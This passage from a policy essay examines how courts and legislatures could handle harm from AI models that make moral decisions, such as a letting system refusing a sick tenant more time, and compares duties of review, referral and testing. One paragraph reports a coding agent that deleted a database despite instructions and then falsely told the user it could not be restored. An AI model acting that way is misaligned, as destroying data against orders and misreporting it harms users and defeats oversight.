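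The duty is fairly weak, however. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that a public body may largely decide for itself what inquiries to make. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Samiul Huq thinks courts can apply it more strictly without changing it, because what a reasonable authority needs to know depends on how much it relies on the system. The Court of Appeal has held that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. That should help people challenging moral decisions, which usually leave officials a lot of discretion.

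Over-reliance on a system could also be unlawful for other reasons. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest that an official who follows a program unthinkingly may be "fettering" their discretion, which means giving up a choice that Parliament expected them to make. When they wrote, no court had applied these principles to automation bias. The tenant would also need evidence of what happened in her case. Kazim and Tomlinson describe Dutch experiments in which 2,854 participants, including civil servants, were no more likely to follow a number from an algorithm than the same number from a human expert. A court therefore can't assume that an official deferred to a program just because one was used.

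The closest precedent comes from equality law. In the 2020 Bridges case, which concerned South Wales Police's use of facial recognition at public events, the Court of Appeal found that the force had not taken all reasonable steps to check that the technology had been trained on unbiased data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If a model marks down people who, because of a disability, need someone else to write for them, a council that never checked for this could face a similar finding.

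Winning in court might not bring the tenant any money. Judges usually cancel an unlawful decision and tell the public body to decide again, and the council could refuse her a second time after better inquiries. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has acknowledged that judicial review may be poorly suited to automated decisions. The Commission is working on a new legal framework for them.

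### Can she sue for her losses?

The tenant's real landlord is a private business, so judicial review is not available. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that existing private law can largely deal with harm from AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the taskforce's view that the lack of a special AI law does not leave victims without remedies. Contracts will usually settle who is liable, and negligence law will often apply where there is no relevant contract. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce thinks careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable than developers of general-purpose models.

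In a negligence claim, the tenant would have to show that she would not have suffered the loss "but for" someone's carelessness. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that this may be hard to prove when nobody can discover why an AI system produced a particular result. But she may not need to know why. An expert could run a test that would be impossible with a human landlord, giving the model her own messages 20 times and the summary 20 times. If the model granted more time in 17 of the runs on her messages and only four of the runs on the summary, she would probably have received the extra time but for the summary.

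A bigger obstacle is that she may have no claim at all. Her lease does not entitle her to extra time, she has no contract with the vendor, and English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. The taskforce is right that the law has suitable concepts, but she had no right to a lenient decision, so under those concepts it may well be that nobody owes her anything.

Data protection law probably offers her a better claim. Both the GDPR and its British version let people seek compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the rules. The landlord probably broke the rules on automated decisions by having the manager approve files almost unread. She would still have to prove that the breach caused her losses.

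### Is a bad moral verdict a defective product?

A product liability claim does not require proof that anyone was careless. The EU has revised its product liability rules in Directive 2024/2853, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) lists stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems among the products covered, while free and open-source software supplied non-commercially is excluded. A developer of AI software counts as a manufacturer.

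Under the directive, a product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Many bad moral verdicts would fall outside this definition because they have nothing to do with safety. If the model refuses a tenant because it gives broken promises more weight than illness, she may think the refusal is unfair, but people disagree about how much weight a broken promise deserves. A verdict that changes with the grammar of a summary is easier to call a malfunction. But a court could still reasonably say that nobody expects rental software to keep tenants safe.

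The argument is much stronger in medicine. Suppose a hospital's software chooses which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, and it ranks one lower because a relative described her symptoms for her. If she dies, the software's fault has caused the kind of harm that product liability exists to compensate. Patients are surely entitled to expect that the choice won't depend on who described their symptoms, even though the hospital may have intended a moral choice between competing claims.

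The directive also limits which losses count. European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The tenant's extra €3,000 in rent and her eviction record are not on the list. Her depression could count because a doctor has diagnosed it, but it is also the harm least clearly caused by the decision. She would have to show that a defect in the software caused it, when losing a home after an illness might have made her depressed anyway.

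The new rules make evidence easier to get. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The Council of the EU justified the revision partly on the grounds that injured people had trouble gathering evidence about complex technology.

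The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The tenant would still have needed a claim under national law to get compensation for unfair treatment, but the directive could have helped people who lost a job or a loan and had a claim they couldn't prove. Wendehorst argues in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that liability law should address risks to fundamental rights as well as to safety. The EU has now modernised its rules mainly for safety risks.

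English law is even narrower. Stevens & Bolton report the taskforce's view that someone can claim without proving fault only if the AI is part of a physical product. This could cover AI in a car or a medical scanner, but not the letting software.

### Should the developer pay?

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee thinks responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

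The committee and the Jurisdiction Taskforce disagree less than they seem to, because the taskforce considered whether courts can decide who is liable, while the committee was more concerned with who ends up bearing the liability. If contracts are the main way to allocate it, as the taskforce says, a small landlord who accepts a large vendor's standard terms may have agreed to bear most of it. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), adds that it can be hard to tell which company in the supply chain influenced an output. It advises businesses to specify who is responsible for matters such as testing, outputs and human oversight.

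The committee's principle is sensible, but under it the developer would not always be responsible. The model's developer is well placed to test whether the model reacts to changes in point of view. The vendor of the letting software chose to feed it summaries. The landlord chose how long the manager had for each file, and only the landlord's staff could have phoned the tenant. A rule that made the developer pay for all the harm would give landlords little reason to let anyone read the messages.

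The committee recommended something closer to shared responsibility. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's own summary, says an AI Bill should require everyone in the supply chain to take care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role and the gravity of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and a single regulator could punish violations. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions, and says that having a human in the loop is not enough to make human involvement meaningful. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that the report does not draft the Bill's clauses, so it remains unclear how a court would divide damages among several careless companies.

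The government's response was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaign groups posted Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which complains about the delay. In a September letter to a different committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. That committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

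In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the publication Transformer reported in December 2026. This rule would fit an agent that started eviction proceedings nobody had asked for. It fits the tenant's case less well, because the landlord wanted the model to decide and intended to act on its answer. Still, nobody intended the answer to depend on grammar.

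### What would a court need to see?

The table lists records that could show whether the reviewer, the deployer or the provider was at fault.

| Record | What it could show | Who may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's tests, and what it told the landlord | The provider knew that summaries change verdicts and kept quiet, or never checked | Provider |
| The tenant's messages, the exact text the model received, and its answer | The software removed her apology or her illness before the model decided | Provider, or the landlord if the landlord set up the summaries |
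| The landlord's instructions, the length of the queue and the time allowed | The manager had no real chance to review the file | Deployer |
| What the manager opened and wrote before seeing the model's answer | The manager had the time and the evidence but ignored them | Reviewer |

Some of these faults can coexist. If the provider warned the landlord about summaries and the landlord never told the manager, the landlord is probably more to blame than the provider or the manager. If the manager complained in writing that ten seconds per file was too little, the complaint may be the most useful record.

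The software should create the records as events happen. Medsker and Virmani argue that explanations produced afterwards are unreliable, because the system that caused the harm can generate false ones. They cite a 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent wiped a database of records on more than 1,200 executives despite instructions not to touch it, then falsely reported that the user could not restore the data. Similarly, an explanation generated by the letting model a month after it refused the tenant may be plausible but have little connection to what changed the verdict.

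Selective logging could make a moral crumple zone worse. If a log shows that the manager spent ten seconds on the tenant's file but omits the other 59 files and the nine o'clock deadline, the manager looks negligent instead of the landlord. The landlord controls the system and may prefer the incomplete log, so the records should include workload automatically and be hard for either side to edit.

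Detailed records would preserve the tenant's medical information for longer and let the landlord watch the manager's every click. Access controls and a fixed deletion date would reduce both problems. But the date has to leave time for a claim, and a tenant may not learn for months why other landlords keep rejecting her. By then the vendor may have replaced the model. If the vendor hasn't kept the old version and its settings, an expert can't run her messages and the summary through it again, and she loses what could be her best evidence that the summary changed the outcome.

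## What rule would the evidence support?

Compensation, if the tenant ever got any, would come too late to keep her in the flat, so a legislature might prefer a duty that stops a bad decision before it takes effect. Human review is the obvious candidate, but a model's answers vary for several reasons, and some of that variation can be remedied with less effort.

### Which remedy fits which fault?

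Random variation between identical runs is the easiest kind to reduce. The software can run the model on the same file several times and use the most common answer. Suppose the model would refuse the tenant more time in 80% of runs. The rarer answer then comes up 20% of the time with a single run, about 6% with a majority vote of five runs, and 0.4% with a vote of 15. Voting helps much less when the runs are almost evenly split. If the model refuses in only 55% of runs, a vote of 15 still gives the rarer answer 35% of the time.

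Voting across repeated runs also can't correct a bias in a model's verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took the most common verdict from three runs on each original story, but changing the story's point of view still altered about a quarter of those verdicts.

When verdicts vary with the form of the question, the vendor can fix one form for everybody, so that differences in form don't give two tenants of the same landlord different answers. But somebody has to pick the form, and the choice affects the verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, models blamed one person alone in 67.2% of verdicts when they had to explain first, 71.0% when they gave the verdict first, and 78.8% when the instructions were in the system prompt. Four models that reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the form changed.

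Huang's results support letting the model state its decision in its own words while a second model records it. The vendor should then keep this format unchanged, because a small edit to the instructions could suddenly change thousands of decisions.

To reduce variation by narrator, the software could restate every file in the same neutral style. This remedy has the weakest evidence, because restating a story itself changed the models' verdicts. A third-person retelling changed 27.3% of them and a plain first-person one changed 21.3%. Those figures compare a restated story with the original. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test whether two people who tell the same story differently get the same verdict after the software restates both accounts, which is what the remedy would need to achieve.

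For now, a neutral restatement of the tenant's messages is safer as a check on the model's verdict than as a replacement for the messages. The software can give the model the original messages and then the restatement, and treat a change of verdict as a warning. If the model received only the restatement, the software might cut the apology from every tenant's file, which would be consistent but unfair.

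The warning may be most useful for refusals. When the models had blamed the narrator alone, surface edits and persuasive cues each changed about 9% of the verdicts, but a new point of view changed 42.3%. Refusing a tenant differs from blaming someone on Reddit, but in both cases the model decides against the person telling the story.

In some cases, the model will still grant time in some runs or retellings and refuse it in others. A person should decide these cases. Disagreement between runs helps to find them, but only moderately well. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that its correlation with later flips is between 0.23 and 0.49 in their results, but between 0.37 and 0.71 in their abstract.

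Repeated runs would miss most of the fragile cases in a model that usually gives consistent verdicts. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of dilemmas, yet changing the point of view altered 17.2% of its verdicts. Even if every dilemma with inconsistent runs were among those that flipped, they would account for less than a quarter of the flips. The software therefore has to compare verdicts across retellings of a dilemma as well as across repeated runs.

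A model's written reasoning can also be a warning that its verdict may depend on how the question is asked. When the reasoning models went back to check their conclusions under all three forms of a dilemma's question, their verdicts matched across the forms only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they rechecked under none of them. Rechecking seems to indicate a hard case without resolving it, since QwQ-32B rechecked often and was still the least stable of the four models.

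It is less certain that people decide divided cases well. van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test referring cases to a person, and cases that get conflicting answers from a model probably divide people too. But a manager can call the tenant, who may supply a fact that decides the case. The manager can then defend the decision to her.

### Five duties compared

A legislature could require human review of every case, review on request, review when the AI's answer changes between runs or wordings, or consistency testing. It could also ban AI from making the decision. The table compares these options for 100,000 requests like the tenant's, assuming an ordinary review takes ten minutes.

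| Duty | Errors it can catch | Staff time | Delay | Easiest way to evade it | Whom it fails to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | Those visible in a single file | 16,700 hours | Everyone waits | Approve files unread | People whose reviewer is rushed or prejudiced |
| Review on request | Those the affected person notices | 2,500 hours, if 5% ask and each request takes half an hour | Only those who ask wait, but the harm may come first | Make the right hard to find or use | People who are ill, ashamed or unaware of it |
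| Review when runs or wordings disagree | Arbitrary verdicts in close cases | 4,200 hours, if a quarter disagree | A quarter wait | Choose settings or wordings that rarely disagree | People the model misjudges every time |
| Consistency testing before and during use | Patterns across many cases | About 180 hours per test | None for individuals | Test easy cases | People harmed before the next test |
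| A ban | All the AI's errors, but none of the errors people make instead | At least 16,700 hours | Everyone waits | Ask a chatbot informally | People whom a human would judge worse |

Testing takes little staff time because the work doesn't grow with the number of tenants. The estimate allows 20 minutes to write each of 500 invented files and two minutes to check each of 500 retellings for changes of substance. Someone has to check the retellings because a few may be faulty. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's sample, 94% of the rewrites passed every check, and the rest had small faults such as a shift in tone.

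Some evidence also suggests that inspecting a product finds faults that someone reviewing single files would miss. The ICO audited AI recruitment tools and found filters that let recruiters exclude candidates by protected characteristics, and software that guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. A manager reading one rejected application would probably have seen neither. The audits also found gaps in the companies' own testing for accuracy and bias, so a voluntary approach had evidently not been enough.

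Review on request is the cheapest way to take account of what the tenant knows, but it works only if she asks for it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights. A duty to notify them would help, although a tenant who is in hospital may not open the letter.

Review triggered by disagreement is unusually easy to game. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their answers are. van Nuenen and Sachdeva set it to 0.4. A landlord could make nearly every run match by setting it to zero, without making the model any fairer. A vendor could also pick retellings it already knows to be harmless. So the regulator, not the company that pays the reviewers, should choose the settings and the kinds of retelling.

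A ban on automated decisions makes sense where the reasons for wanting a human to decide don't depend on how well the model performs, as with criminal sentences. For rent extensions, a ban would be excessive because it would stop software from granting an extra month even to tenants who obviously deserve one, and would send every tenant back to human decision-makers whose inconsistency nobody measures.

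### What would 100,000 cases take?

Suppose a vendor's customers receive 100,000 requests for more time in a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 16,700 hours, or about ten full-time staff who each work 1,600 hours a year. Reviewing only the quarter that flip would take about 4,200 hours, or fewer than three staff.

The comparisons would cost little next to human review. Five runs on each tenant's own words and five on a retelling come to a million runs, or €10,000 at an assumed cent per run. Reviewers paid €30 an hour would cost €500,000 for all the cases and €125,000 for a quarter of the cases.

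The figure of a quarter is rough because it comes from older models judging retold Reddit quarrels. A newer model might change its answer for 10% of tenants when their cases are retold, and reviewing those cases would take 1,700 hours. A vendor that tried several retellings of each case and referred any case where the answer changed might refer 40%, which would take 6,700 hours.

Fewer hours of review doesn't necessarily mean more errors. Suppose, as in the earlier error model, that the model gets 10,000 of the 100,000 cases wrong, and that reviewers correct half of the errors they see but change 4% of the right decisions to wrong ones. The number of errors left after review then depends on how many of the model's errors fall in the divided quarter of cases.

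| Arrangement | Hours | Errors left if half are in divided cases | Errors left if 30% are in divided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Review of the divided quarter | 4,200 | 8,300 | 9,380 |
| Review of every case | 16,700 | 8,600 | 8,600 |

If half the errors are in divided cases, reviewing only those cases, a quarter of the files, leaves fewer errors than reviewing every file. Only one steady verdict in 15 is wrong in that scenario, so reviewers who read the steady verdicts as well would overturn 2,800 correct decisions while fixing 2,500 wrong ones. If only 30% of the errors are in divided cases, full review leaves fewer errors. Choosing sensibly between the two arrangements therefore requires knowing where a particular model makes its mistakes.

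The landlords could also spend the saved time on the cases they refer. The 16,700 hours would allow 40 minutes for each of the 25,000 divided files, which is enough to ring the tenant and read everything she sent.

### What would referral miss?

If a duty of human review applies only when runs or retellings produce different verdicts, no person will see a case in which the model makes the same mistake every time. This could affect many people, since most of the verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's full collection were of the kind that rarely flipped. The duty would also reward a vendor for making such a model's verdicts change even less often.

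The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the steady cases. A 2% sample would be 1,500 files and take 250 hours to review. If one steady verdict in 15 is wrong, the sample would contain about 100 errors, and reviewers who catch half would find about 50. That should be enough to expose a common fault. The landlords could then search the other 73,500 steady files for verdicts based on the same reason and reopen those cases. Reviewers would probably miss a mistake that affects one tenant in 1,000, so individual tenants still need a way to complain.

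The other weakness is legal. Under the British regulator's draft criteria, the 75,000 cases that nobody reads still count as solely automated, even if the software has tested each one ten times. The landlords would therefore owe those tenants the usual safeguards, and a person would normally have to decide any case whose file contains health data. If a fifth of the steady files mention an illness, that would add 15,000 cases and 2,500 hours of work.

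In the EU, referral alone would probably be unlawful for the unread refusals, unless a statute authorised it and contained suitable safeguards. Referral is therefore better as an addition to review on request than as a replacement for it.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

Disagreement shows that a verdict is fragile, but not how much harm it would do. Two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, propose basing oversight on the risks of each use instead. Their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends requiring stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, while letting lower-risk uses develop faster. It also recommends that the EU avoid weakening its existing laws, build the capacity to evaluate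 AI independently of the companies that make it, and learn from incidents and near misses.

In the tenant's case, a mistaken extension is easier to reverse than a mistaken refusal. A landlord who wrongly gives a tenant another month can still file for eviction later, but a wrongful filing may leave a lasting record. The advisers' principle therefore supports treating refusals more strictly than extensions, even when the model is equally unsure about both.

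The proposal is non-binding advice, and human oversight can mean many things. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American nonprofit, asks whether the advisers want to protect the agency of the operator, the overseer or the person affected. A rule that lets a manager overrule the model gives the manager some control, but it gives the tenant none unless she can tell the manager what the file leaves out.

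The evidence best supports a rule that combines several of these duties. The vendor would test the model on close cases before selling it and after every change, using retellings chosen by someone independent. The software would present every tenant's case to the model in the same form and always include the tenant's own words. It could grant more time by itself, but it would have to refer a refusal to a person if the runs or retellings disagreed. It would also have to refer a random sample of the other refusals. Tenants whose refusals were not referred would get notice and a chance to appeal to a person before the landlord filed for eviction.

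Under this rule, the tenant's case would probably go to a manager, because her illness and her broken promise make the decision a close one. If the model refused her every time, she would have to appeal, unless the law on health data already required a person to decide.

### The case against any mandate

If a housing charity handled the 100,000 requests, the €500,000 for full review could instead pay a month's rent for 500 families at €1,000 each. The ICO also expects organisations that automate decisions to face continuing costs for checking suppliers, testing for fairness, keeping records and answering requests, although it does not estimate them. It cites a survey in which 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI, and some of the tools those firms do without would have helped people.

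Cost is a strong argument against full review but a weaker one against testing, because one vendor can test a model for all its customers. A landlord with 50 flats need not run 500 invented files. Testing also looks manageable in the public sector, where examining a few tools closely is far easier than reading millions of files. The ICO cites a count of at least 55 automated tools in use by British public authorities, ten of which make decisions that affect people's legal rights or entitlements or have similarly serious effects.

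A duty of human review can cause delays that hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose 200 people a day ask a council for emergency rent help. Four reviewers who each read for six hours a day, at ten minutes a file, can finish 144 files, so the queue grows by 56 a day. After four weeks, a new applicant waits nearly eight working days for money they may need immediately, and some applicants will lose their homes during the wait.

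The council can avoid most of this harm by letting the software's approvals take effect at once and making only refusals wait. If only a quarter of the files need a person, the reviewers can also clear them the same day. Automation can cause delays too. The ICO points out that a claimant whom software wrongly flags may go through a long review and lose income in the meantime. In the landlord's case, delay helps the tenant, as long as the software can't file while she waits.

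A mandate can also lead reviewers to sign off on decisions without judging them. DG Humana describes a hypothetical housing clerk who may change any placement on a ranked list of applicants but has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each. Cutting the list to the 50 hardest cases would still give her only 48 seconds for each, and these are the cases that need the most thought. If an employer responds to the smaller workload by cutting staff, referring only the hard cases will involve no more real judgement than reviewing them all.

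For this reason the law should regulate reviewers' results as well as their presence. Regulators, rather than vendors, could test reviewers with planted mistakes. They could also set a minimum time per file, but that rule is easier to evade than a test, because an employer can comply by leaving the file open on the screen.

In the long run, the most serious objection seems to be that rules often outlast the problems they were written to fix. Much of the evidence that models change their answers when someone rewords a question comes from models that companies have since replaced, and recent models are steadier. A law that required a person to read every refusal might still apply when the model errs so rarely that reviewers add more mistakes than they correct. By then the law might be hard to repeal, because staff would depend on it for their jobs and politicians would be afraid to seem careless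 about AI.

Referral partly solves this problem because fewer cases need it as models improve. If only 5% of the 100,000 cases divided the model, people would spend about 830 hours on them. The random checks, time limits and tests would not shrink this way, so a legislature should give them an end date. They could lapse after three years, for example, unless a published review found that they still prevented more harm than they caused.

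A vendor could also earn an earlier exemption from referral by proving that its model's cases no longer need it. If an independent tester tests the model on 300 close cases and no verdict changes, the true rate of changed verdicts is probably below 1%. (With no failures in n tests, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n.) The tester should also include files with a wrong ledger, an irrelevant reason or an instruction that the model might ignore, because consistent verdicts alone should not be enough. A new version of the model would have to pass again.

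The right to appeal to a person should remain when the other requirements lapse. A tenant's reasons for wanting somebody to hear her and answer for the refusal don't depend on the flip rate. If the model became as good as its vendor hoped, few tenants would need to appeal, so keeping the right would impose very little burden.
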